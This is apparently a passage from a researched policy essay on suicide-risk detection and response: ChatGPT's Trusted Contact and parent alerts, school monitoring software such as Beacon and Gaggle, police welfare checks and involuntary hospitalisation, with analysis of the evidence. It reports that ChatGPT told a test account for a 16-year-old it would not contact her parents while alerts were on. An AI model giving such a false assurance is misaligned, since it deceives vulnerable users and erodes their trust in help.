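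OpenAI also told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is better than never mentioning the feature, but no alert can go out until the contact sees and accepts an invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. A single screen at sign-up, like the emergency contact line on a doctor's form, would do this at very little cost.

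Even then, Trusted Contact would miss many people. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who feels that way is unlikely to give a chatbot a friend's phone number, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. Lockman still thought the feature could create another opportunity for human support.

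A user can also choose the wrong person, or have little choice. A controlling partner could insist on being the contact and then use an alert as a reason to demand the user's phone. Leaving the transcript out of the alert limits what the partner learns, and the user can remove the partner as a contact, though perhaps not safely.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT sends alerts about teenagers to a parent rather than to a trusted contact the teenager chooses. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, eating disorders. A parent receives them only if the two accounts are linked, which requires the teenager's cooperation, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time.

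It also doesn't help a child who has registered as an adult, unless OpenAI's age prediction software identifies them as a minor. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about middle school, lockers and summer camp. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version.

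The test's best-known result comes from 450 messages that testers sent after the launch from an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the messages warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating.

It is fairer to judge the alerts by whether the parent learned of each kind of crisis in time to act than by the share of messages that triggered one. The 251 messages produced two alerts, a sensitivity of less than 1% if every message counts, but a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about one child and would probably stop reading them after the first few. Both alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on their subject, a clear improvement on the earlier round. In that round, before the launch, 990 messages, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource, also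 produced two alerts, but one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after.

Even the two prompt alerts had serious weaknesses. Neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it had happened ten minutes or three days earlier. No further alerts came, although the testers kept writing about the same subjects. A parent who had a reassuring talk with their child after the first alert could easily take the lack of another as a sign that the danger had passed.

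In a separate experiment, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played four teenagers in crisis, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert. By contrast, when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

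The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of worrying messages rather than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time would have little protection.

OpenAI rejects the experiment's method. Its spokesperson Eric Porterfield said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that account linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the delay to checking the identity of a parent who asks to link an account, since it might otherwise connect a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous. OpenAI added that the delay applies only once and that it has committed to sending alerts in under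 an hour after that. It also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched.

The identity checks are a good reason for a delay, but OpenAI should have told parents about the delay from the start. It added the requirement of about three hours to its help pages only after the Youth AI Safety Institute shared a draft of its findings. A parent who links an account because they are worried that night needs to know that the alerts may not work yet.

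The objection weakens the experiment but doesn't invalidate it. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but the Institute doesn't say how many were in each group. Suppose six had been linked for long enough. If OpenAI's system alerted parents in 40% of such cases, the chance that none of the six would trigger an alert is less than 5%. Six accounts without an alert would therefore be good evidence that the system often misses a first disclosure, while two would be very weak evidence. The Institute could settle much of this argument by publishing how long each account had been linked when its conversation began.

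The evidence that alerts depend on an account's history is even weaker. It comes from four alerts, all on accounts that had also been linked for weeks, so OpenAI's explanation fits equally well. Human reviewers may also have recognised some of the scripted conversations as tests and chosen not to alert anyone.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that some of the institute's funding comes from makers of technologies it evaluates, though the institute says it keeps full editorial control. The funding is less of a concern because the verdict was not favourable. More importantly, the assessment tested only for missing alerts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often parents receive false alerts, such as when a child writes a sad poem.

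Instagram alerts parents when their child repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm content, a trigger that is simpler than a risk score and easier to explain to families. But a girl who repeatedly looks up self-harm because she is worried about a friend will also set off an alert. Telling parents what triggered the alert, and that there may be an innocent reason, gives them a better way to begin the conversation.

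### Alerts to school staff

In school monitoring, neither the student nor the parents choose who gets the alert. It goes to an administrator or counsellor, who decides whether to speak to the student, call home or, in some cases, involve the police. The alert usually includes the text that triggered it, so staff learn much more than a trusted contact would. This helps them dismiss false alarms, but it also lets them read what the student wrote around the worrying words, as in the Vancouver alerts that may have outed students.

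A school has one advantage over a chatbot company, which is that a counsellor can talk to the student before calling anyone and ask whether it is safe to tell her parents. The counsellor may already know that the student lives with an aunt, or that an earlier call home went badly. In an ordinary case there is time for this conversation, which often shows whether the family needs to know anything.

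That advantage disappears if a company's employee phones the parents directly at night, or if a school's rules require a call home after every alert. Schools can preserve it by showing the flagged text only to one or two trained people and letting them decide whom to call.

### When home is not safe

The case for alerting someone close to the user is that human connection protects people from suicide. OpenAI cites expert guidance to this effect, and the psychologists who spoke to NPR agreed. Unlike a chatbot, a parent can sit with a child, remove dangerous objects from the house and book a doctor's appointment. An alert could be the most useful response for a teenager whose loving parents don't know anything is wrong.

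There is evidence that supportive relationships protect people, but that doesn't mean an alert will create one. An alert's effect depends on who receives it, and some parents are part of the reason for their child's distress. Amara, a character in the Youth AI Safety Institute's experiment, is 14. Her mother is dead and she lives with an abusive father. One of the testers' messages warned that contacting him would put her life in danger. The Institute counts the lack of an alert in her case as a failure. It wasn't a good outcome, but the linked parent would presumably be her father, and emailing him could have been worse.

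The Koko trial gives a rough idea of how often an alert might reach an abusive parent. About 3% of the users who confirmed they were in crisis named physical, emotional or other abuse as their most pressing problem. The true share is probably higher, because users could pick only one problem and some who were suicidal because of abuse may have picked suicide. Some of the abusers will have been partners or strangers rather than parents. But if 3% of alerts did reach an abusive parent, a company that sent 10,000 alerts a year would put about 300 young people at risk of punishment or violence.

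Alerts can also lead to the exposure of a young person's sexuality. ChatGPT's alerts to parents give only the general subject, such as self-harm, but a frightened parent may well demand to see their son's phone, and his chats may reveal that he is gay. In the Durham case, a self-harm alert from Gaggle led an unsupportive family to find out about their child's sexuality.

The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends that alerts include the time of the conversation and additional details about it. Adding the time is an easy improvement, because it helps a parent act and reveals almost nothing. More details would help a supportive parent understand what is wrong, but they would also tell a hostile parent what their child had kept from them. Since OpenAI can't reliably tell these parents apart, it is safer to leave out the details and let the teenager decide how much to explain.

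Alerts can also discourage young people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) lists stigma, limited access and fear that caregivers will automatically become involved among the reasons adolescents avoid mental health services. In the Koko trial, fear of the police was the second most common reason for avoiding a helpline. A teenager who stops telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts loses the referrals in its replies as well as the alert. Nobody has published an estimate of how many do this. OpenAI could estimate it by comparing how often teenagers mention such thoughts before and after they link an account, though those who agree to link may differ from those who refuse.

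ChatGPT should say plainly that a parent may get an alert, as it does with Trusted Contact, even if some teenagers then say less. On 17 September 2026, it told a test account for a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although the account was linked to one of them and alerts were on. A real teenager might confide in it because of that promise and then discover, perhaps from an angry father, that it was false. She would have good reason not to confide in a chatbot again, or possibly in a counsellor.

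Letting teenagers nominate a second adult would remove part of the conflict. Trusted Contact is open only to adults, so someone in Amara's position can't name an aunt, a teacher or a friend's mother. OpenAI could invite every teenager to name a second adult when they set up an account, and alert that person if the conversation suggests danger at home. Some parents would object to a stranger hearing about their child before they do, and a few teenagers would name an adult who is dangerous in other ways, so OpenAI would have to check the second adult's identity as carefully as a parent's. For a teenager with no safe adult to name, a private offer of a chat with a trained counsellor is probably better than an alert to the only parent on file.

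## Police welfare checks and involuntary hospital care

When a reviewer believes that someone may die within hours, the company or school may call the police because alerting a relative can be too slow. Officers can reach a person in the middle of a suicide attempt, but they can also arrive armed at the home of someone in no danger, who may then be taken to a psychiatric hospital against their will.

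### From a flag to the front door

A welfare check begins when someone decides that the danger is imminent. At Facebook, staff with experience in law enforcement and crisis response make that decision, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). Facebook said these staff call emergency services in only a minority of the cases they review, but it did not disclose exactly how they choose those cases.

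The company then has to give the police information that it would normally keep private. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops online services from giving users' messages to the government without a warrant or similar order. In an emergency disclosure, however, a company may share messages and account details without one if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the information is needed without delay. The law doesn't require the company to do this, and no judge reviews the decision first.

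Schools have families' addresses on file, but social networks often don't know where their users live, so finding the person can be difficult. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, said the company uses AI to combine clues about a user's location and work out which emergency service to call. A chatbot company may have only an email address and an IP address, and the IP address often reveals no more than the user's town unless the internet provider matches it to a customer.

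In the United States, Facebook's call usually goes to a local 911 centre, where a dispatcher passes a summary to officers. Details can easily get lost, so the officers may hear that a woman has threatened suicide but not that the reviewer's only evidence was one ambiguous post.

Officers can knock and ask questions. US Supreme Court decisions also allow them to enter without a warrant if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside needs emergency help. An explicit message sent an hour ago may well meet that standard, but a gloomy one from last week probably doesn't.

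In one case in Ohio, a woman wrote on Facebook that she was walking home and intended to kill herself when she got there, and Facebook called the police. She told the officer who found her that she had no suicidal thoughts, but he still believed she might harm herself. He told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. He may have been right about the risk, since her post was explicit and people sometimes deny suicidal thoughts to avoid hospital. But her agreement was hardly voluntary, because the alternative was custody.

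Every US state allows involuntary hospital care in a mental health emergency, though the rules differ. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes the process in Pennsylvania. A relative who wants someone examined must first convince an official on a public hotline, but a police officer can authorise the examination on their own. A doctor in the emergency department, who need not be a psychiatrist, then speaks to the person and to whoever made the referral. If the doctor decides that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, the hospital can hold them for up to five days. A longer stay needs a court's approval.

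### Facebook's counts and four police reports

Facebook is the only large platform known to have published totals for its calls to emergency services, and it stopped early.

| Published | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 in one month | Welfare checks that began with automated detection |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 since the effort began in 2017 | Welfare checks that began with automated detection |
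| November 2018 | About 3,500 in a year | People whom first responders reached with Facebook's help |

Davis presented the 3,500 cases as a sign of how well the technology was working. MPR News took the number to exclude Europe and any checks that began with a report from another user, which makes it about ten automated cases a day. That rate is hard to reconcile with the figure of "over 1,000" that Card gave only two months earlier, in September. If the total then was close to 1,000, Facebook must have made around 40 calls a day in between. The September figure may have been out of date or deliberately cautious, or the 3,500 may include some user reports.

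Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the 3,500 as people "who needed help". The company couldn't have known that, because it did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, which it told The New York Times was for privacy reasons. Facebook does not appear to have published a later total, so the best available counts are eight years old.

The newspaper used public records requests to obtain four police reports, including the one from Ohio. In May 2018, a man in Rock Hill, South Carolina, was streaming a suicide attempt. Two people had called the police that night but couldn't say where he was. A Facebook representative also called, gave the latitude and longitude of his phone, and described the trees and a street sign in the video. Officers found him, and he went to hospital.

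The other two calls made no difference because officers had already reached the person. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, a neighbouring police department rang Mashpee police just before 5:16 one morning in August 2017 about a man streaming his suicide. Officers arrived within minutes, but he had no pulse. Facebook rang at 6:09. In Macon, Georgia, officers had found a teenager at her home by the time Facebook rang, and she survived.

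Four reports are too few to establish a success rate, and three of them concern live video, where the danger is unusually clear. It is also unclear from the newspaper's account whether software or another user raised each flag. Both late calls date from 2017, and Facebook may have become faster since. The Rock Hill case is strong evidence that a platform can sometimes help when nobody else can. The Ohio case is harder to judge because nobody has reported what the hospital concluded or how the woman later felt about what happened.

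### Night visits to students' homes

Neosho, Missouri, is a city of about 13,000 people whose schools use GoGuardian's Beacon. Before adopting it, the district had eight suicides in four years, according to GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools*.

The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes the case of a 16-year-old girl who wrote to a friend that she planned to take her own life. Monitoring software sent the message to the school's head counsellor, who sent it to the police. Hours before dawn, an officer woke the girl's mother, Angel Cholka, who hadn't known that the school was tracking what her daughter typed. The mother and the officer found that the girl had already begun an attempt and rushed her to hospital. Everyone else in the house had been asleep, so without the alert her survival would have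 depended on the friend.

A school police officer makes such a visit about three times a year, usually between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., according to the same newspaper report, quoted in Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*. Ryan West, head of the school's police department, said parents tend to be "really unsettled" and hadn't realised a visit was possible, although they all sign a technology agreement that mentions it.

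The district has also handled night alerts by phone. Rodney Griffin, who coordinated the district's laptops, said in WGBH's *Software flags suicidal students, presenting privacy dilemma* (2016) that he alerted a counsellor or administrator at any hour, and that they had phoned a family at around 10 p.m. to say that a child needed checking on. A parent who answers the phone can check on the child much sooner than police can.

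In Fairfield County, Connecticut, monitoring software flagged something on a 17-year-old girl's school laptop as a sign of urgent risk. Her parents' landline rang at around midnight, but they didn't reach it in time, and 15 minutes later three police officers were at the door, asking to see her. The officers established within a few minutes that the words came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life". Her father objected that "people with guns" had come to the house instead of a social worker.

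Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* recounts that a guidance counsellor later told the mother she had felt she had no choice but to call the police. The counsellor said she could not have forgiven herself if she had done nothing and the girl had harmed herself. Most people in her position would probably feel the same at midnight, with an alarming text and no way to ask the girl about it. But 15 minutes is a short time to wait after one missed call. Schools could prevent some of these visits by keeping mobile numbers for several relatives and calling all of them while officers are on their way, then cancelling the visit if a parent finds the child safe.

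Figures on how often school alerts lead to compulsory examinations are rare, but Lurye reports some from Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students. Its school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be dangerous to themselves or others.

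The programme probably received only the most serious alerts, since Lawrence, with roughly a tenth as many students, had more than twice as many alerts in ten months. So the figure doesn't mean that one in seven of all Gaggle alerts ends this way. It also doesn't show how many of the 72 children were found by a doctor to be in danger. The alerts may have been valuable if most were, but if most went home the next day with no diagnosis or treatment, the district put many children through an ordeal for little benefit. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, said that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The district did not comment.

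### OpenAI's policy on calling the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, but that it might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

Three weeks later, OpenAI took a different position on minors. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working out how and in what circumstances it would do so.

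OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change for adults since then. In April 2026 it said that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others, but it did not list calling them among its responses to self-harm. Its description of Trusted Contact in May doesn't mention calling the police. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a list of responses that a spokesperson gave in August, which doesn't include it either. The policy for teenagers is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't say in any of these statements whether the process for contacting authorities about a minor is now in use. Parents should be able to find that out before they link an account.

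Sophie Rottenberg's death is a difficult case for the adult policy. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months but had not told her parents, best friend or therapist how serious her situation was. ChatGPT recommended 988, and nobody knows whether she contacted it. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* said that a human therapist would have had to report the danger, though therapists' legal duties vary by state.

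Her case is a strong argument for doing more than showing a phone number, but a weaker one for sending police, because she talked with ChatGPT for months, which left time for a gentler approach. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need to reach a human trained to assess suicide risk who can get them into care. A company could connect users with such a person in the chat.

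The number of users is another reason for caution. If OpenAI sent police to one in a thousand of the roughly 1.8 million users who show explicit signs of risk each week, police would make 1,800 visits a week, about half the number Facebook reported for a whole year. Most of those users live outside the United States, and around 20 countries still treat attempted suicide as a crime. In those countries, a call to police could lead to the user's prosecution.

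Meta, by contrast, plans to alert first responders when someone talking to its chatbot appears to be at imminent risk. Its long experience with such calls is an advantage, but unless it starts recording what happens after them, it will have no better evidence about its chatbot's calls than it had about Facebook's.

### Harm from police visits

In the worst case, officers on a welfare check kill the person they came to help. The Washington Post found 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which US police shot and killed someone after a call for help on that person's behalf. Not all of these people were suicidal, and the count isn't limited to calls from online platforms. Nobody publishes a national total of welfare checks, so the risk per visit is unknown. It is probably very small, since there were about 60 such deaths a year and American police make a great many of these visits. The risk is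 likely to be higher when the person has a weapon or is too confused to follow an officer's orders.

Fear and humiliation are much more common harms. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes the case of Alicia Raimundo, a Canadian who had attempted suicide years earlier. After she posted the lyrics of a song, an acquaintance reported them to Facebook. Police came to her New York hotel room, took away her sharp objects and told her that they believed she was at risk. The visit lasted two hours. A person made the report in her case, but automated detection can make the same mistake with millions of people's posts.

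Visits can also discourage other people from speaking openly. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, told MPR News that people who fear a police visit might stop having honest conversations about suicide. The same fear kept many people in the Koko trial away from helplines. MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015) mentions a Reddit user who said he was hospitalised against his will after posting about his suicidal thoughts. Accounts like his give other forum users a reason to keep quiet. Marks's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists needless confinement, violent confrontations with police and increased suicide risk among the possible harms.

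### Hospital care in borderline cases

Hospital staff can watch over suicidal people, keep them away from dangerous objects and start treatment, but many studies have found that suicide risk is especially high just after discharge. *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung et al., 2017) puts the rate in the first three months at 1,132 per 100,000 patients a year, so about three in every thousand patients die by suicide during those months.

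This doesn't prove that hospitals cause suicides, because they admit the people already at the greatest risk. Comparing admitted patients with patients sent home will make admission look dangerous even if it helps.

Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Patients there are assigned to evaluating doctors almost at random, and some doctors are much readier than others to order involuntary care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one doctor hospitalises 90% of patients and another 60%, and that 1.4% of the first doctor's patients die within three months, compared with 1.1% of the second's. The two groups were alike when they arrived, so the extra 0.3 percentage points of deaths should come from the 30% of patients whom only the first doctor would hospitalise. If so, hospitalisation raised those patients' risk of dying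 within three months by one percentage point (0.3 ÷ 0.30).

The study found that, among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not, involuntary care raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It also raised the risk of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Both risks nearly doubled. Some of the overdose deaths may have been accidental.

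Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. After hospitalisation, patients' employment and earnings fell, and among those who hadn't recently used a homeless shelter, more began to use one. More than half of the patients had worked in the year before their evaluation, and someone who is suddenly absent for five days can easily lose a job. Emanuel and colleagues found no evidence that hospitalisation made much difference to whether patients used outpatient care or took their medication afterwards, although a short stay is usually hoped to lead to lasting treatment.

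These results apply only to judgement calls, where some doctors would hospitalise the patient and others would not. They do not show whether hospitalisation helps a patient whom every doctor would hospitalise, for example because she was in the middle of an attempt. For the judgement-call patients, the alternative to hospitalisation was nearly always a referral to voluntary outpatient services.

The method depends on the assumption that doctors affect these outcomes only by deciding whom to hospitalise. If the doctors who hospitalise most readily also treat patients worse in other ways, some of the harm attributed to hospitalisation will come from that worse treatment. Deaths are rare over three months, so the estimate rests on few events, and it comes from one county and a preliminary paper. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically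 Shaky*, calls the paper irresponsible and says that its flaws demand retraction. That seems too harsh for a careful attempt at a question that ordinary comparisons can't answer. Still, researchers should repeat the study in another county with similar records before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

The study can't measure the harm of a police visit either. Officers took nearly all the patients in both groups to the emergency department, so any harm from the journey would affect both equally. People flagged online may also be less ill on average than these patients, a fifth of whom died of any cause within five years.

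Even so, the findings matter for platforms, because the case of someone who has written something worrying and then denies being suicidal is likely to be a judgement call. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) reports that caution and fear of liability often drive doctors' decisions in such cases. If a reviewer calls the police as a precaution, the officer and then the doctor may also act out of caution.

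### Whether the lives saved justify the visits

Angel Cholka's daughter and the man in Rock Hill might well have died if the police had not visited. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that people who die by suicide have usually planned it only very briefly, and about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Interrupting a suicidal crisis can therefore give someone decades more life. A frightening quarter of an hour for a family in Connecticut is a small harm by comparison, and most parents would probably accept several false alarms to save one child. Talmage Clubbs, Neosho's director of counselling services, told the newspaper that the software is hard to switch off even in the summer holidays because "somebody can die".

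The argument is very strong when the danger is clear but weakens quickly when it isn't, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose police make 10,000 visits in response to vague posts.

- In the ChatGPT example with the higher threshold, one flag in 870 was followed by a death within the week. At that rate, about 11 of these people would die without a visit. If visits prevent half of those deaths, they save about six lives.
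- Suppose officers kill one person in every 10,000 visits, which is probably too pessimistic.
- Suppose one visit in seven leads to a compulsory examination, as with the Polk County alerts, and doctors admit half of those people. That makes about 710 admissions. If all of them are judgement calls and the Allegheny estimate applies, about seven more people die.

The visits would then cause about eight deaths and prevent six. Now suppose the 10,000 visits are to people who seem to be in the middle of an attempt, one in ten of whom would otherwise die. If the visits prevent half of those deaths, they save 500 lives. Even if all of these people were hospitalized and harmed as much as the borderline patients were, hospitalization would cause about 100 deaths.

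Most of these inputs are guesses. The calculation also understates the value of visits for vague posts a little, because it counts the deaths that hospital care causes over three months but the deaths that a visit prevents over only one week. With slightly more favorable assumptions, those visits would prevent more deaths than they cause. But no plausible change would make them nearly as valuable as visits to people in the middle of an attempt. It makes sense for a platform to call the police when someone describes or streams an attempt in progress, or has a plan for that night and can't be reached any other way, but not just because an ambiguous message got a high score.

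### Crisis lines and civilian teams

Crisis lines send emergency services without the caller's consent much less often than people fear. The 988 Lifeline says that fewer than 2% of calls lead to emergency services, and some of those callers agree to it. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould et al., 2016) examined counsellors' reports on 491 callers whom the counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. The counsellors got about three-quarters of these callers to work with them on staying safe, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of cases.

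People who call a crisis line have chosen to ask for help, so they are probably easier to work with than people flagged by software. But the result suggests that many apparent emergencies don't need a forced response once a trained person has talked to the caller. Facebook's reviewers decide from a post, without talking to the person. Their rate of calling the police can't be compared with the Lifeline's because Facebook never said how many posts they reviewed.

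Someone other than a police officer can carry out a welfare check. Denver's STAR programme sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some 911 calls. In its first six months the teams answered 748 calls, and none led to an arrest or needed police help. *A Community Response Approach to Mental Health and Substance Abuse Crises Reduced Crime* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) found that reports of minor offences fell by about a third in the areas STAR served. The study did not measure suicides, and dispatchers kept violent or otherwise dangerous calls for the police, so STAR's results don't show how such teams would handle a suicide attempt in progress. Civilian teams also depend on local money and staff. The best-known one, CAHOOTS in Eugene, Oregon, stopped serving the city in 2025 after more than three decades.

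A team like Denver's would have suited the Connecticut family well, since the visit only required someone to talk to a teenager about a poem. A school can find out in advance whether its area has such a team and whether it works at midnight. A company that operates worldwide can't keep track of every local service, but its staff can ask the dispatcher for a clinician. They can also read out the exact words that worried them and mention any suspicion that the words may be a quotation.

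## Evidence on whether monitoring prevents suicide

Software can find suicidal people without preventing any suicides, because someone must still reach them in time and help them effectively. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 students at monitored schools would otherwise attempt suicide this year. Forty of them write something revealing on a school account, and the software flags 32 of those students. Staff reach 16 in time and prevent five attempts. Software that flags 80% of the students who write something revealing might therefore reduce attempts by only 5%.

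No published trial appears to have measured the effect of a whole system, from the first flag to the outcome for the person flagged. Newsday reported in 2025 that no independent study had shown that school monitoring lowers suicide rates, and O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether it works. The closest result is for a single product, GoGuardian's Beacon.

### The Beacon study

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint released before peer review, compares youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustments for demographics and region.

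The study uses difference-in-differences. Suppose the suicide rate in the Beacon counties falls from 10 to 9 per 100,000 while the rate in the control counties rises from 10 to 12. A before-and-after comparison would attribute a fall of one to Beacon. Difference-in-differences also subtracts the rise of two in the control counties, which gives a fall of three. The method assumes that, without Beacon, the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

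Similar rates before the pandemic support this assumption only weakly, because the data begin in 2018 and there is only one year-to-year change before 2020 to compare.

Schools also chose whether to use Beacon. A district that can pay for software year after year, and has staff to answer its alerts, may also have hired more counsellors. Adjusting for demographics and region would not remove that difference. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, raised the same problem about comparisons of states' use of the 988 helpline when speaking to Scientific American. Requiring sustained use may make the problem worse by leaving out places that gave Beacon up, perhaps because it wasn't helping.

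Another difficulty is that few young people die by suicide in any one county. *The School Suicide Policy Evaluation Tool (SSPET)* gives a national rate, from older data, of 10.3 per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24. An average county has roughly 20,000 people of that age, so about two die by suicide each year, and one fewer death would halve the county's rate. Sixty-five average counties would have about 270 such deaths in two years. Chance alone could easily move that total by 12% in either direction, but it would rarely produce a gap of 26%. Chance matters more if the study weighted every county equally, because a few small counties could then strongly affect the average.

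The result also looks too large for the number of young people Beacon could reach. A county often has several school districts, and some of its young people attend private schools or have left school. If Beacon monitored half of a county's young people, the suicide rate among them would have to fall by 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. If it monitored a quarter, even preventing every suicide among them would not be enough.

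A broader programme had a much smaller apparent effect. SPRC's *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (2019) summarises a comparison of 525 counties in a federally supported prevention programme with matched counties outside it. After a year, the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 was lower in the participating counties by 0.9 deaths per 100,000, or about 9% of the national rate. Software that costs a few dollars per student could in theory do three times as well, but showing this would take stronger evidence than one comparison of counties.

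Some of the study's weaknesses could hide a real benefit. In January 2020, GoGuardian offered a version of Beacon free to all customers of its Admin product, and in March 2021 it made Beacon free to qualifying schools for the rest of the school year. Some control counties may therefore have used Beacon for a while, and others probably used Gaggle or Bark. If monitoring works, that would shrink the difference between the groups.

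The pandemic could have biased the result in either direction. Counties reopened their schools at different times, and youth suicides in the United States tend to rise when schools are in session. Counties also differed in job losses and access to treatment. If the Beacon counties fared better in 2021 and 2022 for any of these reasons, the difference would look like an effect of Beacon.

Two checks would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers could test whether suicides among people aged 30 to 40, whom Beacon doesn't monitor, also fell in the same 65 counties. If they did, something other than Beacon was probably responsible. The study of 988 made a similar check by looking at suicides among people over 65. The researchers could also test whether the rate fell most where Beacon covered the most students.

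GoGuardian's own staff may have done some of the analysis, since a footnote in the company's blog post about the study begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data" (GoGuardian, 2025). Neither that post nor the company's later press release names the study's authors or a funder. Company involvement doesn't make a result wrong, but outsiders should have the list of counties and the code so they can repeat the analysis.

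### Claims about lives saved

According to the preprint's abstract, "causal inferences are limited" and monitoring "may enhance" wider prevention strategies. In a May 2025 blog post, GoGuardian noted that the researchers drew no causal conclusions, but added that the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role. In a September press release, GoGuardian (2025) listed the result, without that caveat, under Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives". The study can't prove that Beacon saved anyone, for the reasons the researchers gave.

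The same press release claims that Beacon "has prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to its footnote, this is the number of students at risk of harm that Beacon alerted schools to up to July 2024. The estimate therefore assumes that all these students would have come to harm without the alert and that none did afterwards.

Neither assumption is realistic. SAMHSA's survey figures imply that at most 28 in every 100 adolescents with serious thoughts of suicide in 2025 made an attempt that year. At that rate, about 5,200 of the 18,623 students the company flagged and counted as saved would have attempted suicide within a year, even if every alert had correctly identified serious thoughts of suicide. Beacon's most urgent alerts may pick out students at higher risk than this, and some alerts concern violence towards others. But some students will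 have harmed themselves despite an alert.

Alert counts can be even less informative. The school district in New Franklin, Missouri, has about 400 students and uses a free version of Bark. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the software has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, or at least 500 per student.

The Pitch also reports that Neosho, the Missouri district that had eight suicides in the four years before it adopted Beacon, had none in the next four. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a suicide would be about one in 3,000, so something almost certainly changed.

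The software may not be the reason the suicides stopped. A city of Neosho's size would normally have around 2,600 residents aged 10 to 24. At the national rate, about one of them would die by suicide every four years, and there would be a 34% chance of no deaths in that time. Four years without a suicide is therefore fairly ordinary, but the eight deaths before then were highly unusual. Suicides among young people sometimes occur in temporary clusters, so districts that buy monitoring software during one will often see deaths fall afterwards whether or not the software works.

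Tracy Clements, who was Neosho's director of counselling, had also set up a community task force on mental health before Neosho began using Beacon. She doesn't give the software full credit, and points to earlier work that taught students coping skills and where to find help.

But Clements has good reason to believe that Beacon helped. Within weeks of starting a trial version, she received an alert about a student's search. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she found signs that the student was preparing to attempt suicide. She told The Pitch that the software also catches students who hide their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google".

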